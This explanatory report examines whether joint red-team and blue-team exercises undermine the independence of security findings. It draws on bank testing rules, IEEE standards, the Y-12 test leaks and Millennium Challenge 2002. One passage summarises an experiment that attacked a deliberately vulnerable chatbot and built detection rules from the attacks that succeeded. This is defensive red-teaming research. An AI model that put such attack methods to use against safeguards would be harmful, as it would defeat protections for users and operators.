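# Whether combined attack and defence exercises compromise the independence of findings

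## What are red, blue and purple teams, and what makes a finding independent?

A red team is a group of people who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The blue team defends the system and responds to attacks. Banks, armed forces and software companies use the two terms for tests of computer networks, and AI developers have adopted them. For an AI model, the blue team is whoever builds and maintains its safeguards. The teams can work separately, or they can share information and work together during the test. Practitioners call this kind of combined exercise purple teaming, after the mixture of red and blue.

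Joint work lets defenders watch an attack as it happens and start repairs at once, but it also lets the people being tested help shape the test. It is hard to judge in general how much harm this does, because people use "independent" in several senses and use "finding" for results that have little in common.

### A staged break-in at a bank

Suppose a bank hires a security firm to stage a break-in. The firm's testers, called the red team, send a clerk a false invoice, take over her computer when she opens the invoice, and try to reach the system that releases payments from there. The blue team consists of the analysts who watch the bank's network for intruders and the helpdesk staff who will take the clerk's call if she grows suspicious.

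The bank may keep the whole plan from the blue team, which makes the test covert. NIST's *Covert Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines this as a test that the organisation's IT staff don't know about but upper management knows about and has agreed to. Someone inside has to know because the testers are working on live machines, and an analyst who mistakes the attack for a real one may cut off the payment system during business hours. The few insiders who know about the test and manage its risks are the control team. According to *What is TIBER-EU?*, the European Central Bank's explainer on its testing framework for financial firms, nobody else in the tested firm knows about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs such tests at large financial firms, defines a blue team partly by its members being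 "not aware" of the test.

The bank may instead run a combined exercise, in which the testers tell the analysts that the false invoice is on its way and the analysts check whether an alarm goes off. If none does, the analysts write a new detection rule and the testers send the invoice again. By the end of the day the bank may have closed a gap that a covert test would have left open for months, but it will not have learned whether its analysts would have noticed the invoice without the warning.

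Some tests fall between these two. ISECOM's *OSSTMM 3* (2010), a manual of security testing methods, distinguishes six types of test by how much the tester knows about the target and how much the target knows about the test. In one intermediate type, the target knows the scope and dates but not the routes the attack will take. A bank that tells its analysts to expect a test "some time in March" has chosen something similar.

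### Organisational, informational and statistical independence

A test has organisational independence when the tested party does not choose, pay or direct the tester, or edit the tester's report. The test in the bank example meets none of these conditions, since the bank's own managers hired the firm and will see the report in draft. If a banking supervisor had picked the firm, paid it and received the report directly, the test would have organisational independence even though the target was the same.

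Informational independence requires that the tested party not know what the test will contain, and that the tester not take ideas from the tested party. The first condition fails if an analyst is warned about the test. The second fails if the tester works through a list of worries supplied by the bank's head of security, even an honest list, because the tester will then search where the bank has already thought to look.

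Two tests are statistically independent if one test's chance of finding a weakness does not depend on whether the other found it. If two such tests have chances *p* and *q* of finding a given weakness, the chance that both miss it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With *p* and *q* both at 0.7, this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the second firm instead repeats the first firm's steps exactly, it misses whatever the first firm missed. The chance that both miss the weakness stays at 30 per cent, and the bank has paid for a second test that finds nothing new.

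A test can have any of these kinds of independence without the others. If the supervisor chooses and pays the firm but someone at the bank leaks the plan to the analysts, the test has organisational independence but not informational independence. The reverse is true if the bank has its own employees attack in secret, with no help from the security department, because the bank still controls the attackers' salaries and their report. Two outside firms hired by the supervisor and working covertly may still lack statistical independence, because they attended the same courses and bought the same tools, and so overlook the same flaw without ever communicating. Two teams employed by the bank could come close to statistical independence if each chose its target machines at random.

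### How software engineers divide independence

Software engineers met the problem early, because companies that write code for aircraft or spacecraft need someone else to check it. This check, called verification and validation, tests whether the software conforms to its requirements and whether it does what its users need. IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, defined independence for such checks in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012. The current edition, IEEE (2025), also covers hardware and whole systems.

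The annex sets out three parameters of independence. Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. They also need their own tools, or must at least test any they share with the developers, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software. Managerial independence puts the checkers in a separate organisation that decides what to examine, how and when, and that delivers its results without needing the developers' prior approval. Financial independence gives control of the budget to an outside party, so that nobody can cut off funding partway through the work.

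IEEE then grades five common arrangements on each parameter:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the company in charge of the whole system | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
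| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same reviews as the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The integrated form is the closest to a combined exercise. It gives up some technical independence in return for rapid feedback, while another organisation keeps control of management and money. A bank could do the same by having testers sit with its analysts while someone outside the bank hires and pays the testers. Joint work therefore does not have to reduce organisational independence, though in practice technical and organisational independence are often lost together. The term "embedded" can be confusing here because IEEE reserves it for the developer's own employees. An outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer is closer to the integrated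 form, provided that the developer does not control the budget.

IEEE grades the modified form as having rigorous financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a National Academies Press review of the Space Shuttle's software, points out that the checkers and the developers in this form still take both direction and funding from the same organisation. The chapter's view seems sounder, since a separate budget doesn't protect the checkers from whoever controls both budgets. The Shuttle programme also showed that one kind of independence can exist without another. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the programme's chain of command, but the programme funded part of its checking.

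IEEE's managerial and financial parameters make up organisational independence. Its technical parameter covers the tester's half of informational independence and is the closest the standard comes to statistical independence. IEEE warns that in-house checkers can overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. A later annex adds that two independent sources should rarely produce similar errors, but offers no evidence for this. None of the parameters restricts what the developers know about the coming test. This omission makes sense for finished software, because a program runs the same way whether or not its developers expect a test. A bank's analysts behave differently when they expect one, so the defenders' half of informational independence has to come from security testing.

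### Why developers should not be their own red team

*Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007) is a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also tests the security of other government systems. It lists five reasons why a manager would want an independent red team instead of the developers. Each is given as a proverb, without explanation: you find what you look for; you have to know it when you see it; you find it in the last place you look; you cannot call your own baby ugly; and you lose sight of the forest while you cut down trees.

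The proverbs probably describe different failings. Developers search for the faults they had in mind when they designed the defences, and they may stop at the first fault that explains the trouble. They are attached to their work, and they know its details too well to see how the parts combine. The proverb about knowing it when you see it concerns skill instead. Developers and outsiders alike may fail to recognise an opening if they have no experience of attack, so independence from the developers does not correct this failing.

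The same slides recommend cooperation in some cases, depending on the kind of result the manager wants. For what Sandia calls design assurance, a search for flaws in a system that is still being designed, Robbins and colleagues tell managers to bring the red team in early, invite it to design reviews and encourage the two sides to cooperate. For hypothesis testing, which aims to confirm or reject a claim about the system, they tell managers to draw up a measurement plan and to watch for conflicts of interest when choosing the teams.

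### Three kinds of finding

That suggests sorting findings by type of claim. A finding can be a demonstrated weakness, a measurement of how well the defenders perform, or a claim that little remains undiscovered. This division is the report's own, and neither IEEE nor Sandia draws it in these terms.

A demonstrated weakness needs very little independence. If the testers released a payment of one euro from the clerk's computer, then it was possible to release payments from that computer that day, even if an analyst sat beside them and suggested the route. Anyone who doubts it can repeat the attack. The report does have to state what help the testers had. If the control team gave them the clerk's password, they have shown what an intruder with a password can do, but not how hard it is to steal one. A lack of independence can still hide a weakness, because a bank that edits the report can leave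 the break-in out.

A measurement of the defenders is more easily distorted, because it depends on whether they knew about the test. If analysts noticed seven of the testers' ten moves during their normal work, the figure is some guide to how they would respond to a real intruder, but if they knew about the test, it describes how they performed while watching for one. The European Commission gives this as its reason for secrecy, since staff who know of a test are likely to be more alert than usual and so alter its outcome. The bank also cannot conclude that its analysts have got worse because they noticed seven moves out of ten in an announced test and four out of ten in a covert one. ISECOM complains that people make such comparisons too often. It requires outside reviewers who cannot learn the exact type of a test to treat it as the type with the least merit, in which the target knew everything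 in advance and the tester knew nothing. A figure from a warned team needs to be reported with the test conditions, but it still has some value, since moves that the analysts missed while alert would probably have escaped them on a normal day too.

The claim that little remains undiscovered is the hardest to support, because it rests on what the testers did not find. According to IEEE's annex on measurement, when checkers find few faults for the amount of software material they reviewed, the software may be good, the checking may be poor, or both. A short list of weaknesses at the bank is ambiguous in the same way, and only the record of the search can reduce that ambiguity. The reader needs to know whether the bank put any systems out of bounds, such as its oldest payment system, and how many different methods the testers tried. A second test helps if it is statistically independent of the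 first, but hardly helps if it repeats the same steps.

Covert tests are a poor way to show that few vulnerabilities remain, though they are useful for measuring the defenders. A tester who must stay unnoticed follows one quiet path and leaves the rest of the system untested. Aaron Herndon, a consultant at the security company Rapid7, told FedTech (2025) that a red team will not find every vulnerability, only the easiest way in or the one that defenders are least likely to detect. Herndon sells such tests, so this admission runs against his interest. The IT Law Wiki's *Covert security testing* likewise describes covert tests as a way to examine how much damage an intruder could do, not to assess every system or identify each vulnerability. Sandia National Laboratories' *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes a more open method, in which the system's own staff hand over documents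 and join discussions so that the assessors can find as many attack paths as possible. The bank's cooperation can therefore strengthen a claim that few vulnerabilities remain, because it widens the search, but it can also weaken that claim by passing on the bank's own blind spots.

### Access without collaboration

How much the testers may see and whether the defenders take part are separate decisions. In what ISECOM calls a "tandem" test, the tester and the target both know all the details in advance, so the test is thorough but cannot show how ready the target is for the unexpected. In what it calls a "reversal" test, the tester has full knowledge of the target's processes and security, but the target does not know what the tester will try, how, or when. The bank could give its testers the network diagrams, the payment system's source code and a working staff account without telling any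 of its analysts about the test.

European banking rules allow a limited version of this. When the testers are stuck, the control team may give them information or a way into a system, which the European Commission calls a "leg-up". The blue team is still told nothing. Robbins and colleagues note that a red team usually gets less time to prepare than a real adversary. A leg-up makes up for this shortage of time. Outside evaluators who ask an AI developer for access to a model's inner workings are in a similar position, and asking does not by itself make them the developer's collaborators.

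Generous access does reduce the tester's informational independence. If the bank's diagram omits a server that everyone has forgotten, a tester who trusts the diagram will miss it. ISECOM warns that the breadth and depth of a reversal test depend on the quality of the information the tester receives. One of its rules limits this problem by requiring a tester who will have special privileges to test first without them, then again with them.

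## Do combined exercises find and fix weaknesses faster than separate ones?

The usual argument for combined exercises is speed, since defenders can start repairs during the test instead of waiting for a report. This does make some repairs faster, but it is hard to establish by how much because nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell the exercises.

### A combined exercise, step by step

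In the bank example, the testers have taken over the clerk's computer and now want more passwords. Windows holds login secrets in the memory of one of its processes, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy that memory and extract the secrets. Praetorian's *What is Purple Teaming?*, a guide from a security company that sells combined exercises, uses this attack to illustrate the procedure.

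The two teams first meet to choose what to test. According to Praetorian, they typically pick five to ten techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that gives both teams the same name for each attack. The analysts read the catalogue's entry for the attack, switch on the logging that should capture it, and prepare detection rules, which tell the bank's central monitoring system (SIEM) which recorded events should raise an alert. The testers then copy the memory, confirm that the copy worked, post the exact time in a shared chat channel, and wait.

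If an alert appears, the teams check whether it gives an analyst enough information to act on and whether harmless activity would also set it off. If nothing appears, they look for the point where detection failed. The clerk's computer may not have recorded the event or may not have forwarded the record to the SIEM, or the record may have matched no rule. The analysts turn on the missing logging, repair the forwarding or rewrite the rule, and the testers run the same attack again. Someone records the time, the command, the machine and each tool's response so that another team can repeat the test. Praetorian advises another session 30 to 60 days later because changes to the network can break a working rule.

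Combined exercises take up the defenders' time as well as the testers'. In *Purple Team Part 2*, the security company mnemonic looks back on its first year of running them. At first, its testers typed every attack by hand over several days, and one spent a whole exercise acting as secretary. The company later adopted software that runs a prepared list of attacks and logs the time of each, so its clients' analysts no longer lose days of work. The time saved came from automation, which testers could also use without working with defenders.

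### Where the separate route loses time

A covert test followed by a report, a repair and a retest has long gaps between its steps. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* explains that covert testers must slow their scans and other actions to avoid detection, which makes the test long and expensive. The analysts then hear nothing until the report arrives. JUMPSEC, another company that sells combined exercises, describes a client receiving the report two weeks after the testers have left. A good report lists every attack with its time, but analysts often need to see an attack several times before they can write a reliable rule, and by then the testers are no longer there to repeat it.

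The repair itself may account for very little of the delay. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, estimates that writing a detection rule by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes, but did not time anyone doing it.

Suppose that the bank's covert test lasts four weeks, the middle of the range that Praetorian gives as typical, and that the testers copy the clerk's passwords on the third day. They work for another 25 days and the report takes 14 more, so the analysts learn about the theft 39 days after it happened. They then need perhaps an hour to write the rule. Meanwhile, a real intruder could have done the same thing without raising an alert. In a combined exercise, the analysts could have had the rule on the day of the attack. They would also have known that it caught the attack, whereas after the covert test they must wait for a retest.

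Some reports never lead to a repair. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that a red team working alone creates a backlog for defenders who are already busy. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the US Defense Department's auditor, reported in 2020 that parts of the department did not consistently repair the weaknesses that red teams had found, or include the unrepaired ones in their plans for corrective action. Some of those weaknesses dated from an earlier audit. The published version withholds the counts. The audit is weak evidence for combined exercises, because an office without the staff or money to repair a weakness would lack them after a combined exercise too.

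Joint work also speeds up some repairs much more than others. Praetorian says combined exercises put detection ahead of the search for exploitable flaws, so the gaps the bank closes in an afternoon are usually in its monitoring. The new rule alerts analysts to password theft but does not stop it. To prevent the theft, the bank might have to remove administrator rights from hundreds of staff, or replace an old program that needs those rights. That could take months after either kind of test.

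A bank can keep the covert test and still recover some of the lost time by replaying the attack afterwards. The *Purple Team Exercise Framework*, a public guide to planning combined exercises, lists replaying a red team's attack after a test the defenders knew nothing about as one possible goal. The US cybersecurity agency's two-phase tests are similar. In the example above, a replay straight after the covert test would cut the analysts' wait from 39 days to 25, and the testers would be there to repeat the attack.

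### Paths that a covert team leaves untried

A test can only speed up the repair of weaknesses it finds, and a covert team keeps to one quiet path. According to JUMPSEC, the team almost never goes back to check which other paths would have worked. LevelBlue's *We're All in This Together*, an article from another seller of tests, adds that a real intruder may study a network for months, while a red team with a deadline skips methods that take too long. If five routes lead from the clerk's computer to the payment system, a covert team may prove only one of them, leaving four open after the bank closes it.

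An open team can try all five, because it loses nothing if the analysts see it. It can also ask the blue team for information. In LevelBlue's example, the testers examine a few machines without setting off an alarm, then ask where the sensitive application is, which saves days of stealthy searching. LevelBlue calls this a trade of realism for efficiency. At one automotive company, LevelBlue's testers ran hundreds of automated test cases in five days and reran them as the client changed its settings. JUMPSEC reports averages of about 30 attack paths, more than 100 techniques and roughly 20 previously unidentified vulnerabilities per exercise. These figures show that open testing is broad, but JUMPSEC gives no such averages for covert tests, so readers can't tell how much broader open testing is.

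NIST and JUMPSEC differ on what covert teams leave out. NIST says the teams normally exploit the most rudimentary weaknesses to get in. JUMPSEC says they use their most sophisticated methods to avoid detection, and so neglect the cheap, common attacks that most criminals rely on. Both could be right, since a team might enter through a simple flaw and then use custom tools to stay hidden.

Much of the extra breadth, though, comes from generous access and permission to be noisy, and the bank can grant both without involving its analysts. Collaboration adds the defenders' local knowledge and the chance to rerun an attack immediately. LevelBlue describes a client with strong defences that gave its testers credentials whenever they got stuck. It says the testers found serious vulnerabilities that a traditional red team would probably have missed. But it reports no covert test of the same network,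 and a covert team given the same credentials by a control team might have found them too.

### What an open team leaves untested

The trade-off for this breadth is that the bank does not learn whether its analysts would have noticed any of the attacks unprompted. On an ordinary day, the alert about the clerk's computer would arrive among many others, perhaps at the end of a shift. An analyst would have to open it, reject the harmless explanations and persuade a colleague to disconnect the machine. In the exercise, the analyst knows to the minute when the attack will happen and which screen to watch. NIST describes the drawbacks of covert tests at length but still considers them the better indication of everyday security.

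Combined exercises also tend to test attack techniques one at a time. mnemonic says its exercises are not meant to simulate a full-scale attack in real time. Its staff began by writing elaborate scenarios, then found that the test cases they ran were largely independent and did not follow any single attack. Analysts could pass every test without having to connect related events, such as a suspicious invoice on Monday and a suspicious login on Thursday.

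Combined exercises may also fail to test defences against intruders who vary their methods. *Purple teaming in system hacking* (Karhunen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, describes a cycle in which the red team repeats the same type of attack after the repair. The rerun therefore checks a rule against the attack the analysts wrote it for.

Maiorano's experiment gives some idea of how well such rules carry over to other attacks. Maiorano ran a fixed set of attacks against a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, and a program turned each successful attack into a detection rule by filling in a template. Maiorano then tested the rules on two collections of harmful prompts that had played no part in writing the templates. In a working monitoring system, the rules fired on 15 of 50 prompts (30 per cent) from one collection and 7 of 50 (14 per cent) from the other. They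 also fired on 7.7 per cent of harmless messages.

An earlier version of the templates had caught none of the first 50 prompts. That failure prompted the rewrite, so the second collection is probably the fairer test. Part of the shortfall was technical, as the new rules caught 30 of the first 50 prompts before a compatibility problem in the monitoring system halved that number. Analysts who write rules by hand might do better, and results from a chatbot may not apply to a bank's network. Still, a rule that catches an attack when it is rerun may well miss the next variation.

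In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) studied attackers with a strong reason to vary their methods. They built a realistic network of office and industrial systems, invited 52 participants in 12 teams to break in, and deducted points for every alert. Participants could see alerts almost at once and adapt to them. Of the 32 techniques they used, 11 escaped every detection system on the network. This suggests that a scripted run, in which nobody is trying to hide, would miss some gaps. However, no blue team took part, so the result describes detection software and not analysts, and the study did not include a combined exercise for comparison.

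### What the published figures measure

Dale (2019), in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, a SANS white paper sponsored by the security company Core Security, argues that setting attackers (the red team) against defenders (the blue team) does not work and that the two teams should merge. The evidence for speed is a single case, in which a blue team shared its screen with a red team, which took ten minutes to establish that a suspected weakness was a false alarm. The two teams also traced crashes in a payment platform to a real vulnerability, and the organisation patched it.

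Dale estimates that the false alarm would otherwise have taken hours to resolve, but that time was saved in dismissing a nonexistent weakness rather than repairing a real one. SANS promises "measurably better outcomes" on its web page for Dale's paper, although the paper contains no measurements of outcomes.

JUMPSEC describes a more relevant case, in which a client's tool for detecting password attacks was not working. The two teams found the cause, fixed it and confirmed the fix within about an hour. The case shows that joint work can be fast, but JUMPSEC sells these exercises and chose the example.

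Praetorian claims that organisations with regular combined exercises typically see mean time to detect, the average interval between an attack and its discovery, fall by 40 to 60 per cent "for tested attack patterns". It names no source and does not say how many organisations the figure covers or what their detection times were before. It also gives no figure for organisations that ran covert tests over the same period, so new software or extra staff could account for part of the fall.

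The phrase "tested attack patterns" also suggests that the techniques scored were the ones the analysts had rehearsed, which makes the figure much weaker evidence of how they would handle real intruders. If 100 techniques threaten the bank and its analysts take equally long to detect each, an exercise that halves the time for ten of them lowers the average over all 100 by only 5 per cent. The bank would gain more if it had rehearsed the ten that intruders use most.

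Such averages also leave out attacks that nobody detects. If a new rule catches an attack that used to go undetected, but takes three hours to do so, the bank is safer even though its mean time to detect may rise. The average also doesn't measure how quickly the bank repairs a weakness.

Praetorian also cites a 2024 study of Fortune 500 companies, without giving its authors or title. In that study, companies with quarterly combined exercises detected 73 per cent more ATT&CK techniques than companies that relied on annual red team assessments. Even if the study is sound, it does not isolate the effect of collaboration, because the first group exercised four times as often, and companies that can afford quarterly exercises probably have larger security teams. Praetorian warns that combined exercises alone can create false confidence if attackers use techniques outside the practised scenarios.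 It also sells covert tests, so this warning does not conflict with its commercial interest.

LevelBlue reports on a return visit, which is a rarer kind of evidence. When its testers repeated the same automated tests at the automotive company the following year, the client's new defences blocked many of them, so at least some of the repairs had lasted. The testers then had to disguise their attacks to check the defences properly, but LevelBlue does not say how many of these got through.

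Academic research has not settled the matter. For a bachelor's thesis, Karhunen searched five sources, including IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, and found no study that counted how many vulnerabilities combined and separate exercises each fix in the same kind of environment. Karhunen complains that most writing on combined exercises is biased in their favour, but still concludes that the data lean towards them because they improve workflow and reduce stress. The review was not exhaustive, and paywalls made some recent literature hard to reach.

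Combined and separate exercises could be compared fairly. LevelBlue ran combined exercises at four subsidiaries of a rail organisation, each with its own security centre, and put the same effort into each. If two of the four, chosen at random, had received a covert test and a report instead, the parent organisation could have timed every repair. A later covert test of all four, using techniques none of them had rehearsed, would have suggested which approach improved detection more. Four subsidiaries are too few to settle the question, but the same design would work with a larger group.

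There appears to be no published controlled comparison of combined and separate testing. The argument that combined testing is faster is based on the waiting time it removes and a handful of incidents that sellers and trainers describe. These make it likely that combined testing closes gaps in monitoring sooner, sometimes within hours instead of weeks. No one has measured whether it also speeds up the repair of deeper weaknesses, such as the clerk's excessive access rights.

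## What happens to results when defenders know the attack or help to plan it?

Combined exercises save time because defenders learn about an attack before or while it happens. A 2003 test of armed guards at a US nuclear weapons plant gives some idea of how such knowledge can affect results, although the guards were not supposed to have it.

### The 2003 test at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons. Its guards train against mock attackers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the department's internal watchdog, each live test cost between $50,000 and $85,000. To save money, the site simulated most attacks on a computer and used live tests to check selected simulations.

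On 26 June 2003 the guards fought off four mock attacks, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of them. The site's manager suspected a leak, opened an inquiry and then asked the Inspector General for help.

The inspectors found that two guards who were due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Accounts conflicted over who had authorised this. Both guards denied that it had affected their actions or the directions they gave others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was starting. The order of the targets was also meant to be secret, but the inspectors heard that it had spread among the lower ranks after the first attack.

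The Inspector General called the results tainted and said that nobody should rely on them, but did not conclude that the guards won because of the leak. The simulations may have underrated the guards, which is the kind of error a live test is supposed to reveal. Once the guards had seen the simulations, nobody could tell which explanation was right, so the department could not use the results to measure its guards' performance or check its computer model.

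The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, a period in which several companies held the guard contract. The inspectors considered this testimony compelling but found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut Services, which had supplied the guards since 2000, denied passing on any secrets. They said the company trained its guards to defend the site's most vulnerable places, which the tests also focused on, so a guard who didn't know about this overlap might wrongly suspect a leak.

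That could explain why guards were drilling at a building shortly before a mock attack on it. It does not explain the testimony about an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001. About three weeks before that exercise, managers reportedly told the guards the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of a diversion.

### Alertness, preparation and substitution

Even in an honest test, the Y-12 guards had to put on equipment that registered simulated gunshots, which made them more alert than usual. European rules for covert bank tests are meant to prevent this. How much the extra alertness helps defenders depends on how attentive they normally are, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

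Knowing the target also lets defenders prepare for it. Guards told the inspectors that they had parked trucks to use as cover when shooting, and had sometimes agreed on an oral plan that differed from the site's official one. A win under such a plan is weak evidence of how the official plan would work in a real attack. The bank's analysts prepare in a similar way when they switch on the right logging before a combined exercise.

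Managers can also change who defends. Some guards said that managers had replaced less prepared colleagues with the best available, or had kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. A Wackenhut official acknowledged that standby guards had been used in past tests. The company said it had since introduced a procedure that recorded where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. Managers need to know only the date of a test to substitute guards, so keeping the method of attack secret does not prevent it. A bank could likewise put its best analyst on shift, and in a combined exercise it may do so innocently, because she will learn the most.

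Guards also allegedly removed the batteries from their equipment or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline so that the attackers' shots would not count. One of the two accused employees said that guards had tampered with the equipment years earlier, and that managers had acted when they caught someone.

### Defenders who help to plan the test

Wackenhut's staff helped plan the tests in detail and also defended the site. The Inspector General recommended that the department consider whether one contractor should do both, and called for more "firewalls", meaning controls that keep advance information from the defenders.

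Such controls do not stop a planner from steering the scope of the test. A planner who tells the guards nothing could still propose an attack on the best-defended building or leave out one that the guards would probably lose. The inspectors did not report that this happened at Y-12. If a planner did this, the guards' score might be accurate for the attacks they faced, but it would not show how they would perform against the ones left out. Steering therefore most undermines a claim that few weaknesses remain undiscovered.

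A bank could steer a combined exercise unintentionally. If its head of security helps to pick the attack techniques, the easiest to schedule may be those for which the bank already keeps good logs. The bank can limit this bias by letting the testers make the final choice and by publishing a list of what it asked them to leave out.

Testers have reasons to consult the people they test. In August 2012, after a security breach at Y-12, an Energy Department inspection team wrote a test of the guards' knowledge and sent it to the plant's operating contractor to check for accuracy. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that the contractor forwarded the test to the company that employed the guards, where an officer gave it to shift captains as a study aid. The test then reached the guards, along with the answers.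 An inspector found a copy in a patrol car the night before the test was due to be given, and the team had to rewrite the test.

The company's staff said they had not intended to cheat, which the Inspector General found hard to believe. The agency in charge of the plant blamed a contractor official for abusing a position of trust. The Inspector General agreed that the contractor's controls had failed, but thought a deeper cause was federal officials' limited knowledge of security, which had made the department depend on the contractor to check the questions. This seems the better explanation, because once the tested company had the answers, a single careless or dishonest employee could spoil the test.

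### Millennium Challenge 2002

The people who run an exercise can also distort its results by restricting the attackers. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US military experiment that combined computer simulation with live troops. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the experiment's purpose as assessing whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new approach to fighting wars.

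In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructs the event from that report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved. A blue team of 350 people played the US forces of 2007, with some equipment that the Pentagon did not expect to have until well after then. A red team of 90 people, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile state on the Gulf. Controllers judged the outcome of each clash and could intervene. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the red team would have free play and could win.

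Van Riper, the red commander, attacked first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Live troops were waiting to rehearse a landing, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the fleet. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) gives a slightly different account, in which the controllers counted four ships as destroyed, none of them major warships, and based the losses on what the blue team needed to continue.

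Refloating the ships could have given the blue team a second trial against an enemy that was still free to act, so it need not have ruined the experiment. The later restrictions did more damage. Van Riper reports that the controllers told the red team to leave air-defence radars switched on so that the blue team could destroy them, and that they planned to turn off any that survived. One version of the night rules allowed only the blue team to start ground combat. When the blue team could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. According to Zenko, they also forbade the red team to fire on approaching transport aircraft. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper stepped down as commander.

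Kernan defended the restrictions at a press briefing, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the controllers refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons because the live landing had transport planes for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed elsewhere, but the experiment had no time for that. Kernan added that Van Riper had not wanted to know about such constraints.

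Kernan also said the loss of the fleet was partly an accident of the simulation. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match. This put the fleet within sight of the shore instead of over the horizon, where the Navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because they were firing on commercial traffic in the simulation. Kernan firmly denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

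The argument about the ships' position is strong, because Van Riper showed how to sink a fleet in a place where the Navy says it would not have been. When an attack is simulated, even a demonstrated weakness depends on the model.

Kernan's broader, weaker defence was that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise, and that experiments need constraints. But the US Naval War College, as cited in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, defines an exercise as a rehearsal of procedures and an experiment as a repeatable test of a hypothesis. Troops can practise a landing even if the ending is scripted, but an experiment can't test whether a new way of fighting works unless the enemy is able to defeat it.

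The organisers' own report supported Van Riper on the main point. In a passage Zenko quotes, it described the red team's free play as "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. The timetable could have led the organisers to the same decisions, so this does not prove that they set out to make their ideas look good. Van Riper was not neutral either. Zenko describes him as a sceptic who wanted to expose the concepts' weaknesses, but in his own report he rates the effect of each restriction separately and calls several minor.

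Some results remained valid despite the scripting. Kernan reported that the blue commander, while flying across the country, had stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders except for about 15 minutes. This shows that the equipment worked on that flight, regardless of who was winning the simulated war, but not how it would perform against an enemy trying to disrupt it.

Tests of computer networks also restrict attackers. Whetstone (2011) notes in *Information Assurance Assessments* that the ground rules of US military exercises had typically barred cyber attacks that might disrupt training. A bank has a similar reason to stop its testers from shutting down the payment system, but then it does not learn how well its staff would cope with a shutdown.

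### Why disclosure does not restore the measurement

A combined exercise differs from these cases because the red team helps the blue team openly, and the final report can record this help. At Y-12, the people who relied on the test did not know that guards had seen the simulations. In Millennium Challenge, the red commander expected a freedom that the organisers later took away. It would be unfair to treat a bank that openly briefs its analysts as though it had cheated.

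Disclosure is useful when the analysts have no reason to hide the help they received, because the testers can then record exactly which attacks they announced and how much they revealed, and readers can discount the score accordingly. Disclosure also suits work that doesn't need a score. John Sandoz, who led the red team for an earlier US joint experiment, argued that red teams should work with blue teams throughout the development of new military ideas, partly to find ways of countering those ideas.

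Disclosing that defenders knew about an attack in advance does not let readers work out how well they would have done without the warning. Suppose a bank's analysts are warned and notice seven attacks out of ten. A reader who doesn't know about the warning will assume that they notice 70% of attacks on an ordinary day. A reader who does know will expect the ordinary rate to be lower, but 60% and 20% both fit the result. The bank cannot correct for the warning by subtracting a standard allowance, because its effect varies with the team, the attack and how much the testers revealed. At best, 70% is a rough upper limit on the ordinary rate.

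The Energy Department had the same problem with the guards who protect its top officials. The Center for Public Integrity reported that examiners had given these guards advance notice of tests in 2011 and 2012 and drilled them on the correct answers. The evaluator said the guards "were not coached but were provided guidance". Combined exercises include guidance by design. If the examiners had disclosed the guidance, nobody could have accused them of deception, but the department still would not have known how well its guards would respond in an emergency.

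Later disclosure has not corrected the results of Millennium Challenge either. The organisers' final report became public in 2010, and the Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Readers now know that the red team had to let the transport aircraft through, but they still cannot know how many it would have shot down.

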